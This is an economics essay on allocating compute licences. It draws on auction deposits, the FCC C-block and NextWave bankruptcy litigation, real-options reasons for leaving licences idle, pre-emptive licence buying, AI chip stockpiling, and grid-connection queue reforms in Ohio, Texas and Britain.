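Developer A is certain to deploy and would earn 80 from a licence. Developer B has a 50% chance of deploying and earning 100. Otherwise it earns nothing, perhaps because its grid connection never arrives. B would therefore earn 50 on average, so A is the better user.

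Suppose B pays its bid, b, only if it deploys, and otherwise forfeits a deposit, D. Half the time B gains 100 − b, and half the time it loses D. It breaks even when

½(100 − b) − ½D = 0, which gives b = 100 − D.

B can therefore bid up to 100 − D, and it beats A whenever D is below 20. If B must pay in full whatever happens, it bids at most 50 and A wins.

In an open auction, the price rises until one of the two drops out. The table shows the results for several deposits.

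| Deposit | B's highest bid | Winner | Winning price | Seller's average receipts | Chance of deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | B | 80 | 40 | 50% |
| 10 | 90 | B | 80 | 45 | 50% |
| 30 | 70 | A | 70 | 70 | 100% |
| 50, or full payment | 50 | A | 50 | 50 | 100% |

The winning price is a poor measure of how well the auction went. It is highest without a deposit, but the seller then collects half of it on average, and half the time nobody uses the licence. Receipts are highest when the deposit is just above 20, because B still pushes the price up to nearly 80 but no longer wins.

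A deposit that stops B may not stop a bidder with a smaller chance of a larger payoff. A developer with a one-in-ten chance of earning 500 also expects 50 on average, but with a deposit of 20 it could bid up to 320. For A to win, the seller would need a deposit of about 47, more than half of what the licence is worth to A. If a bidder deploys with probability p and then earns V, the most it can bid without expecting a loss is V − D(1 − p)/p, where D is the deposit.

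The deposit matters because B finds out whether it can deploy before most of its payment falls due. The Chinese companies that Washington cleared to buy H200s were in a similar position, since Beijing decided on their purchases months later. If Washington had auctioned those approvals and collected payment only on delivery, companies could have bid high for approvals they might never be able to use.

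### Why cheap credit favours the poorest bidder

Zheng (2001), in *High Bids and Broke Winners*, analysed auctions in which a bidder's own cash serves as the deposit. In the model, several companies submit sealed bids for one item, and the highest bidder wins and owes its bid. The item will be worth v to any of them, or nothing, with probability θ. The bidders differ only in their cash, m, which each keeps private. A winner that has bid more than its cash can borrow the rest at a rate r. It then learns what the item is worth and either pays or declares bankruptcy and loses all its cash.

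The most that a company can bid beyond its own cash without expecting a loss is

b = [v + (r − θ/(1 − θ))m] / (1 + r).

More cash raises the limit on a company's bid if r is above θ/(1 − θ) and lowers it if r is below. For B's prospects, with v at 100, θ at one half and interest-free credit, the limit is 100 − m. A company with 10 in cash can therefore bid up to 90, while one with 40 can bid only up to 60. Actual bids are lower, because bidders want to leave themselves some profit, but the order is the same. The poorest company wins, and it bids more than the item is worth on average.

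The threshold is the interest rate, θ/(1 − θ), at which a lender breaks even if it gets nothing back when the item proves worthless. If the chance of failure is one in five, the rate is 25%. A seller that lends below this rate makes bankruptcy much more likely. Suppose there are five bidders, and each is as likely as not to have less cash than the item's average value. By Zheng's formulas, if the item proves worthless, the winner goes bankrupt 31 times in 32 when the interest rate is below the threshold, and at most once in 32 when it is above. Extra bidders widen the gap, because a larger group is more likely to include somebody very poor or very rich.

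In Zheng's model, lending can still raise the seller's profit if the interest rate is below the market's but above the threshold, because poorer companies bid higher and richer ones have to raise their bids to compete. Zheng also assumes that bidders can't hide their assets or bid through subsidiaries. A rich company that could do so might bid as a poor one.

The form of the auction also affects how often winners go bankrupt. *Bidding into the Red* (Board, 2007) compares a first-price auction, in which the winner pays its own bid, with a second-price auction, in which it pays the highest losing bid. As in Zheng's model, bidders have limited liability, and the winner learns more about the item before deciding whether to pay. The second-price auction leads to higher prices and more bankruptcies, and leaves bidders worse off. Its bidders don't know in advance what they will owe, but limited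 liability makes them less concerned about that uncertainty, because they keep the whole benefit if the price is low and can default if it is high.

Board found that a seller should prefer a first-price auction if bankruptcy is very costly, but a second-price auction if the seller can resell a bankrupt winner's assets to the losing bidders. *Bidding into the Red* mentions the bankruptcy of the British broadcaster ITV Digital, which bid aggressively for the right to show Football League matches and collapsed owing £178 million.

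A seller may even gain from letting bidders default. *Common value auctions with default*, a doctoral dissertation, shows in a two-bidder model that bidders bid more aggressively when they can walk away, and that this sometimes raises the seller's expected revenue. A finance ministry might accept the risk of default in exchange for higher expected revenue, but a government that is trying to get chips into use should not.

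In Zheng's model, a winner defaults only when the item is worthless to everyone, so leaving it idle afterwards does no harm. The model therefore explains why a company with little money might win and fail to pay, but not how licences that other companies badly wanted could stay idle for years, as they did in the case that prompted Zheng's paper.

### The C-block auction

The 1993 law required the FCC to give small businesses a chance to win licences. The FCC therefore reserved the C block, 493 regional licences for mobile telephone services, for small firms and businesses owned by women or members of minorities. *Where Do We Go From Here?*, an April 1997 study by Bazelon, Beider and Moore for the Congressional Budget Office, describes the payment terms. Winners paid 10% of their bids by the time they received their licences, only interest for the next six years, and the other 90% over the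 last four years of the ten-year licence. The government charged them the rate on its own ten-year notes, 6.5% to 7%, which was far below what a bank would have charged.

Bidding ended in May 1996 after 184 rounds over almost five months. The bids totalled about $10.2 billion, or $1.35 per megahertz for each person living in the licence areas. A year earlier, large companies had paid $0.51 for similar licences in the A and B blocks, without an instalment plan. Analysts whom Bazelon and colleagues consulted thought the cheap loan was equivalent to a discount of 20% to 40%. By that estimate, the loan explains between one-third and two-thirds of the price difference. Stronger competition and growing optimism about mobile phones may explain the rest. Bidders had deposited enough money to be eligible for 6.7 times the licences on offer, compared with 1.9 times in the earlier sale.

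Economists judge an auction partly by how strongly bidders compete and whether winners can put together sensible groups of licences. The C block did well by both tests. Bazelon and colleagues also reported a less favourable view, that the easy terms had let uninformed bidders gamble that licence prices would rise before they had to pay.

One large winner, BDPCS, defaulted immediately on 17 licences for which it had bid $874 million. The FCC had not yet issued the licences, so it could auction them again with little harm from the delay. The second auction ended in July 1996, ten weeks after the first, and raised roughly as much as the original bids.

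One buyer in that second sale was NextWave Personal Communications, a company created to bid in the C-block auction. It had already won far more than anyone else, with C-block bids of $4.74 billion for 63 licences. An affiliate later bid about $123 million for 27 more in the F block, which the FCC had also set aside for small firms. According to the FCC's *Order on Reconsideration* (2000), officials found that NextWave broke the limits on foreign ownership, but they granted the C-block licences in January 1997 on condition that it restructure. Every licence also carried a condition that it would cancel automatically if NextWave missed a payment.

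By then licence prices had fallen. The F-block licences sold that month for less than $0.25 per megahertz per person after allowing for their instalment terms, against about $0.80 for the C block. The F-block terms were less generous, which fits the idea that cheap credit had inflated C-block bids. But the F-block auction also had fewer bidders, and investors had recently put a lot of money into other licences.

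C-block winners told the FCC that they could not raise money because of the prices they had bid. The FCC suspended their payments in March 1997 and later offered them several options, such as returning some of the spectrum. None of these let a company keep a licence for less than its full bid, because the FCC thought this would be unfair to losing bidders. NextWave had until 8 June 1998 to choose an option, but filed for bankruptcy that day instead.

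### Nearly six years of litigation

NextWave asked the bankruptcy court to cut its debt. The court agreed that the licences had been worth only about $1 billion when NextWave signed for the loan, and cancelled $3.7 billion of the debt. A federal appeals court reversed this in November 1999. It held that the FCC had chosen who should have the spectrum by their willingness and ability to pay. If NextWave could keep the licences for $1 billion after bidding $4.74 billion, they would go to a company that had not really won them.

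NextWave then offered to pay in full. The FCC refused, saying that the licences had cancelled automatically in October 1998, and auctioned the same spectrum again. Bids reached $15.85 billion, near the end of the telecommunications boom. NextWave had tried to shed most of its debt when the licences seemed to be worth a fraction of its bid, and offered to pay it when they were worth far more. Limited liability should lead a company to behave this way, though NextWave may also have had no better option after losing the appeal.

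The winners of the new auction did not get the spectrum. In June 2001 a different appeals court ruled that bankruptcy law had protected NextWave's licences all along. That November the government agreed to a settlement in which NextWave would give up its licences, the new winners would receive them and the Treasury would get $10 billion, according to the Department of Justice. The settlement needed the approval of Congress and a bankruptcy judge, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Settles Airwaves Dispute With NextWave*, and it never took effect.

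In *Federal Communications Commission v. NextWave Personal Communications Inc. et al* (2003), the Supreme Court held by eight votes to one that section 525 of the Bankruptcy Code stops the FCC from revoking a bankrupt company's licences for missing payments on them. Carlson (2003), in *Supreme Court Rules in Favor of NextWave*, reported that Justice Scalia's majority opinion treated the FCC's regulatory motive as irrelevant. The FCC's main safeguard, the automatic cancellation clause, had therefore failed when it mattered most, after a licence holder went bankrupt.

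NextWave had built some facilities in 95 markets by then, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Court rules government should return unused wireless licenses*. But when the FCC (2004) announced a final settlement in April 2004, it still said the spectrum had lain "dormant for so long". NextWave returned many of its licences and kept others. According to Converge Digest's *FCC Announces Settlement in NextWave*, it had just sold 34 to Cingular Wireless for $1.4 billion, of which $714 million went to the FCC. In 2005 Verizon Wireless bought the rest, in 23 markets, for $3 billion.

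The FCC valued the settlement at $4 billion or more by pricing the returned spectrum at NextWave's 1996 bids. It expected about $1.6 billion in cash, including the original $500 million down payment. NextWave's two sales brought in $4.4 billion. After the further $1.1 billion or so due to the government, NextWave had about $3.3 billion for its other debts, its costs and its owners, minus any extra payment it owed under a clause covering large rises in the value of the spectrum it kept.

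Zheng's model only partly fits this story. Few small businesses could have put down $500 million, so NextWave was probably not the poorest bidder, although it had little money for what it had promised to pay. The value of the licences also swung so widely between 1996 and 2001 that a careful bidder might have got into trouble too. BDPCS and NextWave both failed to pay, but their cases turned out differently because the FCC had already given NextWave its licences.

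### Cash before the licence

The FCC stopped offering instalment plans in new auctions. Under its current rules, most of the risk of default comes before it issues the licence.

Before the auction, each company files an application that discloses its owners and certifies that it is qualified, and the FCC bars companies in default on its licences. Bidders also make an upfront payment, which limits how much they can bid for. The C block also had upfront payments, but the FCC noted in a later order that winners had to raise their deposits to only 5% of their bids soon after the auction. The usual figure is now 20%, typically due within ten business days, and winners must pay the remainder before they get their licences. Under these terms, NextWave would have owed about $950 million within two weeks and another $3.8 billion before it received any licences. It would probably have bid less or,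 like BDPCS, defaulted within weeks.

A winner that defaults owes the FCC any shortfall if the licence later sells for less, plus a percentage that the FCC sets for each auction. Suppose a company bids 100 and defaults, the licence then sells for 70, and the percentage is 15%. The company owes 30 for the shortfall plus 10.5, which is 15% of the lower price. A large firm would take this penalty seriously, but a new company with no money beyond its deposit may be unable to pay, in which case it loses only the deposit the FCC already holds.

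Checking bidders more thoroughly before an auction would catch some problems sooner. The FCC reviewed NextWave's foreign ownership only after the company had won, and granted the licences eight months after the auction ended. But fully reviewing every applicant takes time and money, most of which would be spent on applicants who lose.

These rules also keep out companies that would have made good use of a licence. Suppose a third developer, C, is certain to deploy and would earn 90, but has only 15 in cash. A deposit of 30 keeps out both B and C, so the licence goes to A, which will earn 10 less from it than C would. Even if C could raise the deposit, it would need a lender to cover the rest of its bid before it had a licence to borrow against. Congress asked the FCC to consider instalment payments in order to help companies like C.

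Giving a small company a discount is safer than lending it money. With a bidding credit of 25%, for example, the company pays 25% less than it bids, but it still pays in cash before it gets the licence, so it has no debt to the government to walk away from. If B had to pay in full, a 25% credit would let it bid up to about 67, and A would still win. With a credit above 37.5%, B could bid more than 80 and win, so large credits can also send a licence to the wrong company. Credits don't solve C's problem either, because C still has to find most of the price at once. American politicians still argue about these credits. The Congressional Research Service's *Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Spectrum* notes that Congress could write them into auction law or leave the decision to the FCC.

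A government that auctioned compute licences would face much the same choice. Many AI start-ups have ideas but little cash, and the value of a licence depends on things bidders can only guess at, such as future demand. But some of the uncertainty would be easier to reduce than it was for mobile phones, because the government could check whether a developer has a site and a power contract. Grid operators already ask for such evidence.

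Choosing a winner who cannot deploy would also have different consequences for chips than for spectrum. Spectrum does not wear out, and NextWave's last licences sold for about twice the average C-block price per megahertz per person. A developer that held up a chip licence in court for six years would end up with the right to buy or run obsolete hardware. Developers would therefore be less tempted to hold out for a better price, but the public could not recover the lost computing by reselling the licence.

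Section 525 applies to government bodies, so a US agency that sold compute licences on credit could end up in the FCC's position unless Congress made an exception. The section does not bind a private developer that sells access to a restricted model, although other parts of bankruptcy law may protect the developer's customers. The developer can also charge by the month or by use, so it would lose much less if a customer stopped paying.

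## Why a holder may leave a usable licence idle

NextWave ran out of money before it could build much. But a company with cash, chips and a working power supply can have good reasons to leave a licence unused. It may expect to know more about its market next year, or it may gain more from keeping a rival out than from using the computing the licence allows.

### The value of waiting

A developer holds a compute licence and could deploy today for an expected profit of $20 million. That figure is an average. If demand for its product turns out to be strong, the developer will make 60, and if demand is weak it will lose 20, because it can't recover what it spends on installing the machines. In a year it will know which. If it waits, it will deploy only if demand is strong, so it has an even chance of making 60 and otherwise loses nothing. At a discount rate of 10%, waiting is worth

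½ × 60 / 1.1 ≈ 27.

The developer is therefore better off leaving the licence idle for a year, even though using it now would be profitable on average. There is a 50% chance that it will never use the licence.

Dixit and Pindyck's book (1994) is the standard account of this reasoning, which is known as real-options theory. Waiting has value when an investment is hard to reverse, its payoff is uncertain and the opportunity will still be there later. If any one of these conditions were missing, the developer in the example would deploy at once. If it could get all its money back when demand proved weak, deploying now would be worth 30. If it were certain of making 20, waiting would only reduce that to 18 in today's money. If the licence expired before the year ended, waiting would be worth nothing.

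McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, found that under reasonable assumptions a firm should wait until a project's benefits are twice its cost. A company might therefore be right to leave a $1 billion data centre unbuilt even if its benefits would be worth $1.8 billion, though an official reviewing the idle licence may find that hard to believe. Firms often also have to decide how much to build. Pindyck showed that with moderate uncertainty a firm should install much less capacity than it would if it could undo the investment. A company licensed for 10,000 chips might install 4,000 and keep the rest of the licence for later expansion.

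Competition makes waiting less valuable. If the developer's delay let a rival take a third of its customers, the 60 would fall to 40 and waiting would be worth only 18. AI companies that think they are in a race have less reason to leave a licence unused than a mining company has to leave a copper deposit undeveloped.

### Why permits and chips differ

A holder has a reason to wait when its permit has no expiry date and no holding charge, because it can keep its choice open for free. If the permit covers a fixed number of chips, technical progress adds to the incentive, since a holder that waits a year can use the permit for better chips.

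Progress has the opposite effect on a company that has already bought its chips, because the chips lose value while they sit in a warehouse. In the example, waiting stops being worthwhile if a year's delay cuts the profit from strong demand by more than about 27%, from 60 to below 44.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in a November 2025 podcast interview, Patel's *Satya Nadella*, that he slowed the company's data-centre expansion in 2024 partly because he did not want to get stuck with "four or five years of depreciation on one generation" of chips. He also wanted capacity in more countries and for more kinds of work. The analyst Dylan Patel, who took part in the interview, had cut his forecast of Microsoft's data-centre capacity by 2028 from 12 to 13 gigawatts to about nine and a half. Microsoft left little idle while it waited, because it gave up sites it had planned to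 lease, and competitors such as Google, Meta and Oracle took them. If it had held free permits that never expired, it would have had little reason to give them up.

Old chips can become more expensive to rent. Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck* reported in spring 2026 that the price of renting an Nvidia H100, launched in 2022, had risen by about 30% since November. An owner who rented one out by the month could have collected the winter's rent and then raised the price. Rising prices therefore give owners a reason to avoid long fixed-rate contracts, but not to leave a working chip switched off.

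### Buying a licence to keep out a rival

The idea that a company might buy something valuable with no intention of using it comes largely from work on patents. In 1982 the economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued that an established firm may patent an invention just to stop others from entering its market. Norbäck and colleagues (2020) call a patent left unused in this way a "sleeping patent".

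The same reasoning can apply to a compute licence. An incumbent AI company earns 100 while it has a market to itself, and an entrant needs one more licence to compete. If the entrant gets the licence, it will earn 35 and the incumbent's earnings will fall to 40. The entrant will bid up to 35, but the incumbent will bid up to 60, the amount it stands to lose. The incumbent wins at a price just above 35 and is almost 25 better off than if the entrant had won, even though it runs no extra chips.

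The incumbent outbids the entrant whenever it would earn more alone than both firms combined would earn in competition, here 100 against 75. This is common when the two firms sell similar products, because competition lowers prices. The bids don't include what customers would gain from lower prices, so the auction gives the licence to the wrong company. However, an entrant whose product reached many new customers might earn 65, and would then outbid the incumbent.

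The argument depends heavily on only one licence being for sale. If there are two and the entrant needs just one, the incumbent has to buy both to exclude the entrant. At 35 each they cost 70, more than the 60 it would protect. A government that issues new licences every year makes exclusion expensive in the same way. Under the AI Futures Project's plan, for example, the cap on compute would double annually.

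The number of incumbents also matters. Suppose two incumbents earn 38 each, and a newcomer would earn 20 and reduce each of them to 26. Together the incumbents would lose 24, more than the newcomer would earn, so they would jointly gain from outbidding it for the licence. But neither would pay more than 12 alone, and each would rather the other bought the licence, so the newcomer gets it unless they collude.

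The entrant may have other ways to get compute, such as renting it abroad or using older chips. If there is an even chance that it will enter the market without the licence, the licence is worth only 30 to the incumbent. The entrant would also bid less, so the incumbent could still win, but the licence would protect it much less from competition.

Two early replies to Gilbert and Newbery affect how well their argument applies to licences. In one of them, *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, Reinganum pointed out that they treated invention as certain. When it is uncertain and the winner would take most of the market, the incumbent has less reason to invest than the challenger, because success would partly replace profits it already earns. This objection is weaker when the argument is applied to buying up compute licences, because the highest bidder in an auction is sure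 to get the licence.

Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, showed that their result assumes nobody can transfer a patent afterwards. If transfers are allowed, an entrant that is better at inventing wins the patent race but can then sell the patent to the incumbent, so the monopoly may survive. Resale would not help much in the licence example either. An entrant with the licence could earn 35 by using it, or up to 60 by selling it to the incumbent. An incumbent with the licence would refuse the entrant's offer of 35.

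An incumbent that buys a licence to block a rival may also use it. It leaves the licence idle only if more computing would not increase its profits. When customers are waiting for capacity, the incumbent does best by taking the chips from the rival and running them itself, so a regulator that looked only for idle machines would miss the blocking.

### Telling the motives apart

A holder's response to an offer for the licence can reveal something about why it is idle. A holder with no power supply and no prospect of one should accept almost any price. The developer waiting for news about demand would want more than 27. The incumbent might sell cheaply to a firm in another line of business, but it would refuse anything below 60 from a direct rival.

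This test works less well on a company that expects its grid connection in six months, since it will also want to keep the licence. A regulator would also have to check whether the company has a site, a power contract with a date in it and orders for the remaining equipment. An idle licence is much harder to justify if the company has a hall that is powered and cooled but empty.

### Do AI companies hoard chips?

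Microsoft and Amazon have both had AI chips that they could not plug in. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that power was a bigger problem for the company than the supply of chips, and that it lacked "warm shells" (buildings ready for machines), according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft CEO says the company doesn't have enough electricity*. Microsoft was also renting computing capacity from other companies, which it would probably not have done if it could have used its own idle chips. This supports Nadella's explanation, although a chief executive would naturally rather blame a lack of power than admit to buying too many chips.

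Microsoft was still short of capacity a year later. Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay?* reported that the company cut its annual spending forecast from $175 billion to $170 billion in October 2026 because some rented GPU capacity was arriving late. Its cloud revenue had grown by 48%. Leaving equipment idle would also be expensive. About three-quarters of the $45.2 billion Microsoft invested in the September quarter went on "short-lived assets", according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft beats expectations fuelled by Azure cloud business* (2026). If those assets last five years, leaving them all idle for one quarter would waste about $1.7 billion.

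Amazon's case is less clear-cut. In October 2026 Business Insider described internal emails about a programme called Early Rack Receipt, under which Amazon takes ownership of Nvidia server racks earlier in the supply chain. Singh's *What are dark GPUs* (2026) reports that Amazon expected about $5 billion worth of racks in August and around $3 billion worth a month after that. Some racks went to warehouses because the data centres meant for them lacked power. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Is Buying Billions in AI Chips It Can't Turn On* reports that Amazon called it "best business practice" to keep finished hardware close to where it will be installed. The article also notes that the emails do not show that all the incoming racks are idle.

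The company has customers for the chips. In July it told investors that even $220 billion of capital spending would not let it meet all of the year's demand (Boston 25 News, *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*). In October its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers took the capacity almost as fast (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). That is about 185,000 chips a month. If a rack of 72 chips costs $4 million, which is only a rough guess, the August delivery contained about 90,000 chips, or two weeks of installations at that pace. A stock of that size looks more like a buffer than an attempt to corner the market. However, each later month's racks would need up to 107 megawatts, so the stock could grow quickly if new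 power came late.

Amazon's stored chips are switched off because it lacks the power to run them. It acquired them early because they were scarce and it wanted to be sure of having them. An analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis told Hindustan Times that there were not enough chips to fill the data centres under construction, so other companies could perhaps have been using some of the racks in Amazon's warehouses. Acquiring chips early and storing them comes close to hoarding for later gain, although there is no evidence that Amazon meant to deprive its rivals. It was also expensive for a company whose free cash flow over the previous year was minus $42.4 billion.

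Competition authorities have been more concerned about who gets to use working chips. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission reported on Microsoft, Amazon and Google's partnerships with the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic. They warned that such deals could affect other developers' access to computing, which can happen even if every chip is in use.

Some estimates of idleness are much higher. *Why 95% of enterprise GPUs sit idle* (Sherman, 2026) repeats a figure from Cast AI, a company that sells software for making better use of computing. Sherman works for io.net, which rents out GPUs, so both firms benefit if customers believe the figure. We also can't tell from it why the capacity is unused.

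Hoarding inside AI companies is better documented. Some researchers exaggerate how busy their GPUs are to stop managers from giving them to another team, according to benchmark.pl's *Sztuczna inteligencja marnuje miliardy. Wąskie gardła hamują rozwój*, a Polish article based on reporting by The Information. These researchers have electricity and working machines, and they pay nothing to keep the GPUs. A company that received free compute licences from a government would be in much the same position.

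### Limits on how much one company may hold

An ownership cap limits the share of licences that any one company can have, which directly addresses purchases meant to keep out rivals. If the incumbent in the example had already reached its cap, it could not bid and the entrant would get the licence. The cap would not affect a small company that was waiting for better news about demand.

The FCC adopted a cap of this kind for mobile telephone spectrum in 1994. No company could hold more than 45 of the 180 megahertz available for such services in any area, so each area had room for at least four competitors. The FCC raised the limit to 55 megahertz in 2001 and abolished it at the start of 2003. Mergers reduced the number of national mobile operators from six in 2003 to four by the end of 2005. The cap had probably helped keep ownership spread out, although the telecommunications crash also gave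 companies reasons to merge. The number of operators doesn't show whether they used their spectrum more fully under the cap.

Operators objected that the cap stopped them from growing to an efficient size. They said they needed more spectrum in crowded cities to carry more calls and introduce mobile data, and the FCC accepted enough of this argument to raise the limit.

The objection is stronger for compute, because a large training run needs its chips in one cluster. If a country licenses 100,000 chips and caps each company at 25,000, nobody can do a training run that needs 40,000. A government that wants to slow AI development might welcome that, but one that wants its chips used well would not. The cap would do less harm if it counted only the chips each company has licensed but not yet deployed. A company could then grow as large as it liked, as long as it deployed its chips before acquiring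 more.

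## Deposits and proof of readiness: the queue for grid connections

A cap on undeployed chips limits how much one company can leave idle, but it doesn't stop a company that can't use a licence from getting one. The issuing body could instead check whether each applicant can deploy before awarding a licence. Electricity regulators have begun to do this with data-centre developers, many of whom would also want compute licences. A developer asks the network company for a connection of a given capacity, and engineers study whether the network can carry the load. If the developer accepts the network company's offer, it holds a place in a queue, often for years, while the company builds lines and substations. Network companies have traditionally served developers in the order they applied.

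### Why the queues grew

In Great Britain, the electricity demand that networks had contracted to connect rose from 41 gigawatts (GW) in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025. About 73 GW of this belongs to some 315 data-centre projects, according to *Curate* (2026), a consultation by the energy regulator Ofgem. Peak demand for the whole country is 45 GW. Only about 2 GW of data centres are connected so far (Anthony at GridteamAI, *Britain's data centre boom is a queue*, 2026).

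Joining the queue costs little more than the paperwork and the studies, while land becomes much more valuable once it has planning permission and a grid connection. Some firms therefore secure both and sell the site. Ofgem explains that such a firm may need to sell only one or a few sites to make a good return on its whole portfolio. A developer that intends to build one data centre also has reason to apply in several places, because any one application may fail. Developers can also change the type of project a place in the queue is for, and at least 9 GW of the data centres in Britain's transmission queue began as battery projects.

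Suppose a land developer has a 5% chance of selling a 100-megawatt (MW) site at a profit of £30 million. Its expected profit is £1.5 million, so if an application costs £100,000, it should apply for every such site it can find. Serving requests in order of arrival also gives developers a reason to apply before their plans are ready. Each new request lengthens the queue, which makes the places in it more valuable.

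### What regulators ask for

A study fee is the simplest remedy. Texas requires at least $100,000, or $200 per megawatt for a 500 MW project. Ofgem puts the average cost of building a data centre at £9.5 million per megawatt, so a fee of this size deters only very casual applicants.

Texas law also requires developers to prove they have a right to the site, such as ownership or a lease, according to Law360's *How New Law Transforms Large-Load Power Projects in Texas*. This prevents applications for land a developer has no claim to, but a developer with rights to five sites can still apply for all five. The Public Utility Commission of Texas (2025) therefore listed disclosure of duplicate requests as evidence it might want before counting a project in the state's demand forecast. This depends on developers being honest, though, and a utility in another state may never see what they disclose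 in Texas.

A deposit for each megawatt costs speculators more. The developer gets it back when the site connects and loses it if the project fails. At the lowest rate Ofgem has proposed, £237,500 per megawatt, the land developer above would have to put up £23.75 million. If it recovers the deposit when it sells the site, it needs about a 44% chance of a sale to break even. At the highest proposed rate, £712,500, it needs a 70% chance. A company that would build and run the data centre has more to gain. Ofgem's model values a hypothetical 100 MW site connecting in 2029 at £210 million, so the company would break even with a 10% chance of success at the lower rate or 25% at the higher. The deposit would therefore remove most land speculators, but some genuine builders would still hold places for unlikely projects.

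Ofgem compared a fixed deposit with one that shrinks as the project passes milestones and one that grows over time. A growing deposit is best at getting failing projects to leave, because the developer must decide whether to continue each time it rises, but it makes joining the queue cheap. Ofgem chose the fixed deposit because it is simple to run and deters speculators from the start, although each of the other two had more support among respondents to its earlier consultation.

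Ofgem favours a deposit for battery projects that increases over time. BCLP's *Ofgem Proposes New Commitment Fee To Tackle Battery Storage Queue Oversubscription* (2026) describes a minimum of £3,000 per megawatt that would rise to £5,000 after six months and then by £5,000 every six months. It would reach its maximum of £25,000 after two and a half years if too many projects stayed in the queue.

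Forfeitable deposits can also keep dead projects in the queue. A developer loses its deposit if it leaves, but if it stays it loses only the interest and might still find a buyer. The power company NRG (2025) suggested to the Texas regulator that developers who withdraw early should get their full deposit back. They would forfeit it only if they withdrew after signing a connection agreement and after the grid operator had included them in its plans.

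Under a minimum-payment contract, the customer pays for most of the power it reserved, whether or not it draws that power. With an 85% minimum, a data centre that reserves 100 MW and draws 20 MW pays for 85 MW. Such a contract discourages developers from asking for more than they need, which a refundable deposit does only weakly. Pennsylvania's new model tariff makes customers pay minimum charges even if they end their service, according to K&L Gates' *Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission Adopts Model Interconnection Tariff For Large Load Customers* (2026). Unlike a holding charge, a minimum payment adds nothing to the bill of a customer that uses what it reserved.

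### Ohio: from 30 gigawatts to 5.6

AEP Ohio, the state's largest utility, had stopped taking on new data centres by summer 2025 because 50 customers wanted a total of 30 GW. That is about three times New York City's peak demand, according to E&E News' *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*. That July, the state regulator, PUCO (2025), ordered the utility to introduce a separate tariff for data centres.

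Developers in the queue had 45 days to request a formal study and pay between $10,000 and $100,000 for it, according to the law firm Vorys. Those who missed a deadline went to the back of the line. Nobody could sign a contract until the study was finished, according to slides by the utility's parent company, AEP (2025). Power Magazine's *Regulator Approves AEP Ohio’s Landmark Data Center Tariff* reported that large customers who signed had to pay for at least 85% of their subscribed electricity for up to 12 years. A customer that turns out to need less can ask AEP Ohio to try to reassign up to a quarter of its capacity.

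By February 2026, developers had signed agreements for 5,642 MW, a fall of more than 80% from the original requests. New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks* cites the figure from the utility's letter to the regulator. The $100,000 study fee can hardly explain the fall, since it is trivial next to the cost of a data centre. The 12-year minimum payment probably caused most of it, but the requirements were introduced together, so nobody can separate their effects.

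The Ohio Manufacturers' Association, which challenged the tariff in the state's Supreme Court, argued that AEP had never given regulators concrete evidence of the 30 GW, according to the Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026). If the association is right, the tariff mostly removed projects that would not have been built anyway. Planners still benefit from a shorter list, but they haven't gained 24 GW of usable capacity. The figures also don't show how many serious developers left to build in another state. The 5,642 MW is under signed contracts for data centres due to open by 2030, so it is too early to know how many will be built.

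### Texas: a law without a price

In June 2025, Texas passed Senate Bill 6, which required the state's utility commission to set connection standards for sites that need more than 75 MW (Foley & Lardner, *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections*). The commission's March 2026 draft included a non-refundable fee of $50,000 per megawatt. *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update* (Boldt, 2026) describes the substantial financial obligations the draft would place on developers.

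The Texas commission dropped the non-refundable fee and extended the deadlines when it adopted the final rule on 18 September (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). A 500 MW project would have paid $25 million under the draft, and now pays a flat $100,000 for its study. Developers still post security. But if a project falls two years behind schedule and its utility reports the capacity as unused, the utility deducts any unpaid bills from the security and returns the rest, according to *Texas Makes It Cheaper for Data Centers to Tie up the Grid* (Novaknown, 2026).

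The queue kept growing while the commission was writing the rule. In June 2026 it stood at 438 GW, almost 90% of it for data centres (Walton, 2026, *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*). By August it had passed 474 GW, more than five times the Texas grid's record demand. Governor Greg Abbott then ordered an audit. The grid operator, ERCOT, paused its first group study of large projects and stopped approving connections for data centres of 75 MW or more.

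In September ERCOT provisionally put 204 of the projects, totalling 66.4 GW, in its top tier and 158, totalling 127.9 GW, in a second tier. It left 373 projects, totalling 302.2 GW, out of the group study, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. ERCOT must report by 10 December on which projects remain eligible. At the end of November there was no public sign that it had lifted the pause.

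Developers in Ohio dropped out when staying in the queue became expensive, whereas staying cost developers in Texas very little, so officials there had to examine the projects and exclude the weak ones. Texas may move closer to Ohio's approach, because a standard contract that the commission's staff proposed in November would set a minimum bill based on the customer's contracted peak demand.

### Great Britain: ready projects can still be too many

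Britain first reformed its queue for power stations and batteries, giving priority to projects that were ready. Ofgem credits the wider reforms with bringing forward 7.8 GW of projects by an average of six years. However, about 90 GW of batteries are operating or still hold a place in the queue, while the country needs around 29 GW by 2035. This is partly because the reforms protected projects already well advanced. Readiness tests can remove projects that will never be built, but somebody still has to choose among the ready projects if there are too many.

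In July 2026, Ofgem proposed combining its deposit for data centres with a series of tests. Soon after accepting a connection offer, a developer that plans to lease out its building would have to show a preliminary agreement with a customer for the computing. Later it would need a firm order for transformers or similar equipment with long delivery times. Before construction it would have to show an investment-grade credit rating or committed financial support, an independent certificate for its design, and a binding contract for part of its capacity. Ofgem leans towards requiring that contract to cover at least 20% of capacity for a year. A developer that failed a test could lose its place in the queue.

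The deposit would apply only to projects of 40 MW or more, which gives developers an incentive to apply for 39 MW instead. Ofgem therefore prefers a threshold of 10 MW for the tests. It would also require a director of every project applying for power to sign a letter stating whether the project is a data centre.

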